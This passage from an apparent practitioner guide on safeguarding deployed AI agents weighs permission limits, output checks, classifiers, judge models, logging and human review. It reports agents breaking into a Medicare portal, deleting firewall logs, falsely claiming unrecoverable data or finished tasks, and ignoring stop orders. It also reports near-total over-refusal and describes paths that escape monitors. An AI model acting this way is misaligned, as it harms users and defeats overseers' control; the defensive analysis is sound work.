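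How much limits on access and permissions slow an agent depends mostly on whether a model helps to write the rules. Narisetty and colleagues counted about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent, but *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), which used a different setup, found that Progent took only 1.2 times as long as an undefended agent. In the same comparison, DRIFT, which also plans before it acts, took 7.3 times as long. Fixed rules add almost no delay. Yu and colleagues' check takes microseconds, and KAIROS adds about two milliseconds to each file operation or network request, not counting any time spent deciding doubtful cases.

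Systems can also recover some of the lost work. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse every action that its policy could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks, and the attack success rate did not fall. Compared with refusing doubtful actions, holding them for a second decision by another model or a person about doubled the share of tasks completed. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that offers the agent a permitted way to continue when it blocks a call. No attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of the tasks.

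### Actions that never reach the check

All of these results assume that the check sees what the agent does. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as calling a tool on another server, starting a program, opening its own network connection or scheduling a job for later. They then work out which paths a control would see in eight arrangements, from no control to a monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every file and network operation.

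The simplest gateway, which sits between the agent and its tool servers, reliably covers only one of the 15 paths. Five paths escape every arrangement except the kernel monitor, even when the others are combined. These five include background programs that outlive the call that started them and jobs handed to a scheduler. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the arrangements with narrower coverage.

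They also ran 15 test actions on real agent software and compared each control's log with a record from the kernel. One setup, which combined Microsoft's gateway with the agent software's own permission system, checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files and reading credentials. The kernel control they tested checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but nobody tested that combination. The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the coverage table comes from analysis rather than testing. "Checked" means only that the control saw the action, because guardscope does not measure whether the control made the right decision.

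A company can avoid most of this problem by not creating these paths. If the refund agent can call only three tools and can't run code, it has no command line to start a background program from.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, similarly argues for limiting access first, because filtering at run time usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools, partly because some actions cannot be undone. He gives the example of a purchasing agent that may order only from approved vendors. This rule is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials. If it also had a command line and a general payment account, someone would have to find and guard every other way of paying a vendor.

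Koch offers an argument but no measurements, though guardscope gives the argument some support, because each extra path is one that a check might miss. KAIROS is a partial counterexample, since it gives a coding agent considerable freedom and still stops most attacks. But it first isolates the agent, so everything the agent does has to pass through the monitor. If a filter is added to an agent with a dozen open paths, some of the agent's actions can bypass it.

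### What the limits cost and what they miss

A wrong rule can stop a system from working, just as an attack can. Yu and colleagues had a model turn written policies into rules. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer's identity was verified, including the two tools that verify identity, so no conversation could start. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for the retailer passed their checks. They also replayed the surviving rules against records of earlier conversations. During development, this exposed one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in tasks that had gone well. Any team with logs can run the same test before turning on a new rule.

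Agents that work through a command line are much harder to limit than some other systems, because one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of these designs on such agents. Its version of Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured, and its control modelled on CaMeL barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The original systems might do better, but a team with a general coding agent should expect to rely more on isolation and less on rules about individual calls.

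Limits also don't prevent harm within the permitted scope. The bank's policy allowed payments to people the user had paid before, and in 8 of 288 attack cases Yu and colleagues' agent sent such a payment at the attacker's request. Paying the kettle owner's dishonest $40 refund claim is the same kind of failure. The company can lower the refund limit or have a clerk approve larger refunds, but any useful refund agent will sometimes pay people it shouldn't.

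Access limits also can't catch a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, and so does CaMeL. The account assistant could read only a customer's own records, call only permitted tools, and still tell her that she has 60 days to dispute a charge when she has 30. It still needs the limit on lookups before launch, because nobody can undo a disclosure. The hospital's drafting assistant gains almost nothing from any of these measures, because it has no tools to restrict and they wouldn't stop a wrong dose from reaching the nurse's screen.

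## What do output checks catch?

An output check can keep a wrong dose off a nurse's screen only if it has something to compare the dose with. Some checks compare the output with a fixed format or a written rule and always give the same result for the same output. Others rely on a trained model's estimate, which can be wrong. Natanzi and Tang prefer fixed rules wherever a rule can express the property being checked, because people can audit a rule and it doesn't depend on a model reasoning correctly under attack.

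### Formats and business rules

A format check tests whether the output has the right structure. The refund agent's tool call must contain the name of an existing tool, an order number of the right length and a positive number for the amount. Ordinary code can test this with near certainty, and it catches cut-off replies, misspelled tool names and stray text in a field that should hold a number. A format check can't detect a wrong refund amount, because $900 and $40 are both positive numbers.

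A business rule compares the output with facts that the model didn't write. To enforce "a refund cannot exceed the purchase", the code needs the price from the order database. If it took the price from the model's summary of the order, a planted instruction could change both the refund and the price. The hospital could store a maximum dose for each drug and body weight, which would stop a draft that gives ten times the normal amount but not one that gives a normal dose of the wrong drug.

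*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many faults rule-based checks miss. The researchers planted faults in records of clinical AI agents' work. A rule-based checker found 71% of them, a majority vote of language models found 87%, and the two together found 97%. The benchmark's own grader found 91% but accepted all 38 runs with a deliberately skipped laboratory check. Because the researchers chose the faults, a hospital shouldn't expect the same percentages for errors that arise naturally.

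### Comparison with source documents

A grounding check compares the account assistant's answer with the documents the system retrieved, which is useful because nobody can write a rule for every sentence the assistant might produce. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which code looks for each value from the answer in the source, allowing for small differences in wording, and checks that the sums add up. This would catch an invented balance. A more flexible version uses a model to decide whether the source supports each claim, so it can also handle paraphrases.

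*HalluGuard* (2025) reports how two such models, both developed by others, performed on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of eleven datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, so guessing would get 50%. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised checker, scored 77.4%, and Qwen3-32B, a general model more than four times as large, scored 77.6%. If each model's two error rates are equal, it misses about 23% of unsupported claims and rejects about 23% of supported ones.

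Scores varied widely around the average. Both models scored about 60% on a collection of expert questions, which is not much better than guessing. They scored 84% and 86% on RAGTruth, which tests text that models wrote from supplied documents. The account assistant's work is closer to RAGTruth, so checks on its output would probably score nearer the higher figures.

Even a perfect grounding check is only as reliable as the documents it uses. *AuditKIT* (2026) warns that in banking, a grounded answer can rest on a source that is out of date or that the customer has no right to see. For example, if an outdated policy page gives customers 60 days to dispute a charge, an answer that repeats that deadline will pass the check. AuditKIT therefore adds checks that don't need a model, such as whether the document was current on the date of the decision and whether the cited source exists.

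### Classifiers for harmful text

A classifier estimates whether a text belongs to a category, such as threats, medical details or instructions for making weapons. Developers train it on labelled examples, so it needs no source document, but it may fail on text unlike those examples.

Some of the best published figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tries to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a classifier that needs very little compute, reads the numbers Claude produces internally as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system blocks an exchange if their combined score is too high. The larger classifier reads the question and the answer together, because an attacker can ask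 Claude to call a chemical a "food flavouring", which makes the answer look harmless on its own.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one method that drew detailed answers to most of the eight target questions. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share wrongly refused can't be higher. The system adds about 1% to the computation, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

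Most companies shouldn't expect to match this, because a company that rents a model usually can't read its internal numbers and so can't build a probe. A low average can also hide high error rates in one subject. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from one chemistry test and 26% from a harder one.

Independent results for ready-made classifiers are much worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, missed 34.5% of the harmful items it was tested on, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Among general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. These models are fairly old and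 small, but teams still use open models of this size because they are cheap to run.

Checks also vary widely in speed, and slower ones are not always more accurate. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 27 to 57 milliseconds per decision for its own classifiers, against 792 for a comparable one that writes out its reasoning first. The faster design was slightly more accurate at spotting harmful requests.

### When failures are rare

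Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 90 harmful outputs, miss 10, and flag 999 harmless ones. About 8% of its 1,089 flags would be correct.

The table varies the classifier while keeping the same 100,000 outputs. The last three rows apply the error rates that Hu measured.

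| Classifier | Harmful outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 81 | 9,690 | 0.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46 | 9,790 | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 84,715 | 0.1% |

Catching every harmful output would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it almost sixfold. Some of Hu's harmless items were chosen because they look harmful, so these models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic. False alarms would still have to fall much further before a person could read all the flags.

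Grounding checks have the same problem. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 80.8% of flagged answers contained unsupported material, but so did 34.9% of all answers in the test. If only 1% of answers had contained unsupported material and the checker's error rates had stayed the same, about 7% of its flags would have been correct.

About 8% of the flags in the example are correct, so the classifier raises about eleven false alarms for each harmful output it stops. It is worth using only if a harmful output is at least eleven times as bad as a false alarm, which depends on what happens after a flag.

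Suppose the account assistant's classifier looks for another customer's details and replaces any flagged reply with an offer to speak to a person. Each day, 999 customers have to wait for an answer, but the classifier prevents 90 irreversible disclosures. The company should accept that trade. Ten disclosures still get through each day, though, so the classifier can't replace the limit on which records the assistant can look up.

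The refund agent is different because the business rule already stops the $900 refund, which leaves a classifier to catch mostly $40 claims for kettles that work. Reviewing the 1,089 flags at five minutes each would take clerks about 91 hours a day. At $40 an hour, the company would spend around $3,600 to prevent at most $3,600 of wrong refunds, and 999 honest customers would wait longer for their money. The saving would be smaller in practice because clerks can't tell from an email whether a kettle leaks.

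A team can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding to flagged questions more gently. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead of refusing to answer them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company accepted these false alarms because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%.

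A second check on the flagged outputs can also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 81 correct flags and about 10 false ones, so 89% of flags would be correct, but missed outputs would rise from 10 to 19. Two similar models tend to make the same mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

### A second model as judge

A model judge is a language model that assesses an output against written criteria. It can judge qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a reply answers the question, but it is the least predictable kind of check.

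MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses judge models to review outputs after users have received them. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, report that the judges failed about 140,000 of 2.5 million outputs and test cases over six months. A second model disagreed with 94% of those failures. On one day, the share of answers that passed for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% because a vendor had upgraded the judge model, not because the answers had got worse.

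The team rewrote the criteria to cover only clear failures and chose a judge model for each criterion. For most criteria, it also ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run agreed. Before the changes, 24 of 4,002 flags were correct, compared with 43 of 88 afterwards. The new judges still caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set, but the team had designed those failures to be unambiguous, so subtler ones may get through.

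Other judges mostly err by approving bad work. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models assessing feedback on 366 incorrect student programs accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the opposite error, with models often rejecting correct code, especially when the prompt asked for more elaborate reasoning. A team therefore can't assume which way its judge will err, and has to test it on examples of its own good and bad outputs.

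Adding more judges may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was at least 0.94 for judges from one model family and about 0.7 for another. A correlation of 1 would mean that every vote repeats the same mistake. In the clinical study, rules and judges worked better together because they missed different faults.

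Sometimes the judge detects a problem but its finding has no effect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations. In one batch of 100, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate failed none of the conversations. The judge had only three criteria: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts and filed 113 under tone of voice. The category made no difference to the result because nobody had connected the judge's scores to the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests.

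Judges are also poor at spotting when an agent wrongly claims to have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) scored judges on how well they ranked real successes above false ones in simulated customer-service tasks. No judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect. If the refund agent writes "your refund is on its way", a few lines of code that check for the payment are likely to be more reliable than a judge.

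### Where the answer itself does the harm

Output checks should come first where a person will act on what the system writes and limits on access can't make the text accurate. The hospital's drafting assistant is the clearest case, because a nurse can read a draft and still miss a dose that is plausible but wrong.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a chatbot's wrong answer can cost its operator money. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including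 interest and fees.

The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Either way, a grounding check against the linked page would have had a good chance of catching the error.

In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte's Australian firm would repay part of its fee for an A$440,000 government report. The published report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that don't exist. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. A classifier for harmful text would have passed every page, and a judge model without access to the sources might have accepted the references. A program that looked up each paper in a library catalogue and searched the judgment for the quoted words could have found both kinds of error.

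The three running examples therefore need different checks. The ordinary drafting assistant can start with a reference lookup for any text sent outside the company. The account assistant needs a grounding check on statements about deadlines, fees and rights, since a customer may rely on them as Moffatt did. The refund agent can start with format checks and business rules, which cost almost nothing and catch its most expensive mistakes.

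### Checks that run too late or look in the wrong place

A check on the refund agent's final email can catch a rude reply, but the payment has already gone through by then, so the company also needs to check the refund tool call before it runs. A check can also come too late for text. If the account assistant displays each word as the model produces it, the customer may have read another person's address before the check finishes. The company can hold the whole reply until the check is done, or run the check continuously on the partial text, as Anthropic's classifiers do.

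Other checks run in time but test for the wrong thing. Suppose the account assistant sends a customer's correct address to her former partner. A grounding check passes the address because it matches the record. A classifier for private data can recognise an address, but blocking every address would also stop customers from getting their own. The check has to compare the person asking with the owner of the record, and a program that can do that should already have limited the lookup to the person's own record.

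Some errors break no rule. A $40 refund for a working kettle is a mistake, but it has the right format, price and customer. The clinical study also found that in nine of 587 accepted runs, the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. Only a record of the agent's steps could show that it had skipped the lookup.

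## What are logging and monitoring worth?

A record of the refund agent's steps can reveal a skipped lookup that no output check would catch. The value of monitoring depends largely on what the record contains and how soon somebody reads it.

### What a usable record contains

Suppose the agent has refunded $40 for a broken kettle. A useful record of the case would contain at least these entries.

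| Entry | Example | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model version and the version of the company's prompt | Whether errors began with an upgrade |
| Retrieved sources | The order and the edition of the refund policy | Whether an old policy or a planted text misled the model |
| Tool calls | The refund command, the order number, $40, and the payment software's response | What the agent changed |
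| Refused actions | An earlier attempt to refund $400, which a business rule blocked | Whether someone is probing the system, or a rule is too strict |
| Approvals | The clerk's name, what she saw and how long she took | Whether anyone read the request |
| Identity | The credential the agent used and the customer it acted for | Whose access to cancel |

Several programs produce these entries, so each entry needs a time and a shared case number. Without the case number, an investigator has to match entries by time alone, which is hard when the agent handles fifty emails at once. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists logs scattered across separate machines among the barriers to monitoring.

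Teams can easily forget to log refused actions because nothing happened, but a run of refusals can be the first sign of an attack or a faulty rule.

The team has to log events as they happen, because running the same email through the model again may produce a different tool call. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this problem, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said that vendors may hold some of the evidence and that contracts should cover access to it. A company that rents its model should therefore ask before signing whether the provider will announce model changes and how long it keeps its logs.

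### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario deleted the firewall logs because its permissions allowed it to. The refund agent's account should be able to add log entries but not change or delete them, and the company should store the log under a different account. The payment software should also keep its own list of refunds, which would include any that bypassed the agent's log.

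The model's description of its own work can't replace this record. Replit's coding agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his database, but he then restored it.

A log can also stop working. In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. The agencies want operators to test their own monitors by attacking them, and to have shutdown rules for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI, or super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can also apply to companies that deploy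 such agents.

A shutdown rule for the refund agent could make the payment software pause refunds whenever the log stops accepting entries. Customers would sometimes wait an extra hour for a $40 refund, which seems reasonable if it prevents the system from ever paying out money without a record.

### How alerts work

An alert is a rule that a program applies to the record. The simplest kind counts events. For example, the program might message an engineer when one sender causes more than five refused calls in an hour.

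Another kind uses a canary, a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The October practices suggest canaries for detecting agents that have gone beyond their intended bounds. The company could add an invented customer to its database and raise an alert whenever anything reads her record. This alert would produce very few false alarms, because no real email concerns her, but it would miss an attacker who reads only real records.

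Other alerts compare current behaviour with normal behaviour, so the team first has to know what is normal. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues summarise said baselines and thresholds were missing, and some practitioners recommend recording normal behaviour for 30 days first.

A language model can also read the log and look for oddities that no rule describes. But the log contains strangers' emails, so an instruction planted in one of them can reach this model too. The model should therefore be able to raise an alert and do nothing else.

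### What an earlier alert saves

Suppose someone edits the refund policy and the agent starts refunding postage that the company doesn't owe. Each payment is small and within the agent's limits, but together they cost $200 an hour. The company loses $48,000 if it notices after ten days (240 hours), but only $800 if it notices after four hours.

These figures assume that someone stops the agent as soon as the alert goes off. More generally:

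loss = cost per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until someone stops it)

If the four-hour alert reaches an inbox at 9 p.m. on Friday and nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the fault runs for 64 hours and costs $12,800. Someone on call, or software that pauses refunds automatically, would save $12,000 of that.

Noticing an extra $200 an hour in refunds within four hours may also be difficult. Suppose refunds normally average $1,000 an hour, with a standard deviation of $300, and the company wants an alert only when the total is three standard deviations above average. An extra $200 in one hour is well within the normal range. Over *n* hours the extra refunds add up to $200*n*, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to $300√*n* if the hours are independent. The extra refunds reach three standard deviations when 200*n* = 900√*n*, or after about 20 hours, when the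 company has lost about $4,000.

A more specific signal would work faster. If the agent almost never refunded postage before the policy changed, ten postage refunds in an hour would stand out at once. But the team would have to think of counting postage refunds separately, and it can't anticipate every fault.

### Harm that is over in seconds

If an agent deletes a database in three seconds, an alert will come too late to stop it. The log may still help with recovery, though only if the company has a backup. It shows when the deletion happened and which tables it affected, so the company can restore a copy from just before that moment and then redo the later changes. Without the log, the company may restore an older copy than necessary and lose a day of good data.

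A disclosure is also immediate, but the same fault can cause thousands of them. If a faulty lookup makes the account assistant show strangers the records of 30 customers an hour, it would expose 120 people in four hours and 7,200 in ten days. The company can't undo the 120 disclosures, but it can use its logs to find and warn those customers.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a similar point from Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who spoke at a June 2026 conference. He said an AI system may already have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. If each of those decisions does a little harm, an alert that stops the agent automatically is far more useful than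 one that sends an email.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented recent delay involves an OpenAI agent and the Australian government. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme run by Services Australia.

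Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
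| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | About 36 hours |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness | 4 days |

OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account. The record was good enough for OpenAI to tell the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. But apparently no alert had brought the run to anyone's attention in June.

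An alert that day might not have prevented the intrusion, which happened within about an hour, but it could have let Services Australia fix the weakness much sooner. The agent had needed no account or password, and the weakness was still there when the agency confirmed it in September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

Better monitoring at OpenAI would not have shortened the 29 days between its internal note and its email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government caused the last five days of delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the official investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

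### Warnings that go unanswered

A warning can also fail to reach the people who could act on it, as happened at CISA, which advises other organisations on security. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to CISA's cloud accounts in a public code repository. The researcher tried emailing a contractor and using a CISA platform meant for weaknesses that affect the wider community, not CISA itself. Nine emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem on 15 May 2026, when a reporter asked about it. CISA admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) adds that CISA then lost more time because it had to write a plan for this kind of incident while responding to it.

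CISA has also tested how well other organisations notice intruders. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure operators, carried out at their request. At one, CISA's testers took over several workstations and moved on to other systems, and the security centre never flagged them. At the other, the security centre caught and isolated the first attempt. Two cases can't show how common either result is, but the first shows that having a security centre doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an attack.

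The refund agent's team can easily test its alerts by triggering one on a Saturday night and timing how long someone takes to pause the agent. This would give the team a measured figure for the second half of the loss formula. The company should also give customers a clear way to report mistakes, since a customer may notice a wrong refund before any program detects it.

### Checking the other safeguards

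Logs can also show whether other safeguards have any effect. If a clerk approved each of the last 1,000 refunds in three seconds, the approval step probably adds delay but little protection. A check that has blocked nothing for six months may be unnecessary or broken, and the team can find out which by sending it a known bad request. MagicSchool's daily scores revealed a change in its judge model, and Yu and colleagues discovered from records of old conversations that one rule would have blocked almost every legitimate call.

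However, the record of refusals doesn't show what a check missed. To find that out, the team needs labels showing which outputs were wrong, and according to the literature that Rao and colleagues review, these labels often come late, cost a lot or don't exist.

Checking a random sample of refunds can help estimate the error rate, but only for errors that show up in the records. Suppose a clerk compares 300 randomly chosen refunds with the orders and the policy, and finds no errors. If 1% of all refunds were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true error rate is probably below 1%. At five minutes per refund, the check takes 25 hours and costs $1,000 at $40 an hour. It won't catch customers who falsely claim that a working kettle is broken, because those refunds also match the records.

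The October practices define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Blocked refunds are often near-misses, and a team will usually have many more of them to learn from than successful thefts. The agencies' definition of an incident covers only what an agent does uninstructed, so it excludes actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection. A company that pays out refunds should count both kinds of action, since it loses the money either way.

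### What NIST found

Rao and colleagues' report draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It lists the problems that practitioners and researchers described, but doesn't measure how much harm monitoring prevents or how common each problem is.

Many of the problems concern what to do with the data. Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor, that there were no trusted standards, and that organisations had no plan for when they detected something unusual. Some weren't sure who was responsible for fixing an incident. Others mentioned the cost of monitoring long agent tasks and the difficulty of hiring people who understand the results. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts could have blind spots and be overconfident.

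These findings are a reason for a team of three engineers to start by monitoring only a few things. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, from whether the system still works as intended to its effects on human flourishing. The refund agent's team could reasonably start with alerts for wrong payments and signs of attack, and record for each alert who will respond and what that person is allowed to switch off.

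Some models may reportedly behave differently when they detect monitoring. A team can't rule this out by reading the model's explanations, but it can compare them with records from other software. If the payment software lists a refund that the model never mentioned, the team has found a problem, whatever the model's reason for omitting it.

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the May 2026 workshop. According to Executive Gov, one finding is that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss a prompt injection or an unauthorised action by an agent. For example, a $900 refund looks much like a $40 one in network traffic, because the same program contacts the same payment software with a valid credential. Another finding is that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services. The company also has to revoke the agent's credentials,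 so the record should show which ones the agent holds.

NIST plans to update its incident response guide and may also update its log management guide. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines, so a team that launches this year will have to decide for itself what to log.

### The case for putting monitoring first

A team without records has to guess which other work should come first. It may spend two months on an injection detector when most of its losses come from an outdated refund policy. Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal policy violations, such as oversharing information or misguided AI behaviour, rather than malicious attacks. But the refund agent reads email from strangers, so attacks could cause a much larger share of its unauthorised transactions. A month of the team's own records would be better evidence than the forecast.

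Logging also has to start early, because a team can't go back and log last month's tool calls. A team can add an alert in March and run it over January's records, but only if it kept them. Basic logging is fairly easy to add, too, since the program that runs each tool call already has most of the details.

### The case for putting it later

Monitoring prevents very little by itself, so it can't replace the limit on which records the account assistant can look up. The drafting assistant needs little monitoring, because an employee already reads each draft.

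Somebody also has to read the alerts. A team that turns on forty alerts in its first week will probably get so many false alarms that it stops reading them, and two good alerts would then be more useful.

The log can also create a new risk. If the account assistant's log stores every prompt in full, it gradually becomes a second copy of the customer database, often with weaker protection. MeriTalk reports that the workshop participants saw a tension between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the private information in them. The company can reduce the risk by storing a customer record's number instead of its contents, restricting who may read the log, and deleting old entries.

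However, early deletion can destroy evidence before anyone looks at it. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion up to 54 days after it happened, so a rule that erased everything after 30 days could have erased the evidence of it.

Most of these objections apply to alerts and stored text rather than to a basic record of versions, tool calls, refusals and approvals. The refund agent's team could therefore start that record on the first day and keep it for a year, while deleting the text of ordinary emails after a month or two. It could keep the full text of refused calls and disputed refunds for longer, because an investigator is most likely to need those. If nobody blocks or disputes an attack, the team would still delete the email containing the planted text on the usual schedule. It could then identify the payment but might never learn what caused it.

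## When does human review work?

A log can show that a clerk approved a refund in three seconds. More time would help only if she could then tell a bad refund from a good one. Whether she can depends on when she sees the refund and what her screen shows.

### Four forms of human oversight

| Form | Example with the refund agent | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A clerk must consent to any refund above $200 | The wrong refund itself |
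| Review of samples afterwards | A clerk compares 20 past refunds a day with the orders and the policy | Repeats of the same mistake |
| Live supervision with a stop button | An operator watches the agent correct 500 customer records and can halt it | The rest of a run that goes wrong |
| An appeal route | A customer whose refund the agent refused can ask a person to look again | Lasting harm to that customer |

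Every form of human review needs a reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority, and an accurate description of the action. A company can easily appoint a reviewer who lacks one of these. A clerk who has ten seconds to review each refund can't open the order, and a new clerk may not know the refund policy. A clerk has no real authority if a manager overturns most of her refusals to keep waiting times down. If the AI agent writes the summary that the clerk reads, an attacker who takes over the agent with a planted instruction can also change that summary.

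Sample review is the least hurried kind of human review, because the clerk can do it next week. Live supervision works only if the harm is slow enough to interrupt and the stop button actually stops the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. A stop button should therefore end the program or cancel the agent's credential instead of sending the model another instruction.

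### How many actions can a person read?

Suppose the refund agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and a clerk needs one minute to review each. Reviewing them all takes about 33 hours, which is more than four clerks can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. If software sends only the riskiest 5% for review, one clerk can get through those 100 actions in an hour and 40 minutes.

One minute may be too little or too much time for a review. In one experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with a plain approval prompt and 33 seconds with linked evidence (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). People who checked an agent's answers against a record of its steps needed nearly four minutes each (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). Programmers who caught a hidden fault in an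 agent's code spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*).

| Time per action | All 2,000 actions | Riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | 9 hours | 27 minutes |
| 33 seconds | 18 hours | 55 minutes |
| 1 minute | 33 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 133 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 10.8 minutes | 360 hours | 18 hours |

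Even the slowest kind of review is affordable for a few actions a day, but no small company can give four minutes to everything.

### When the risk label is wrong

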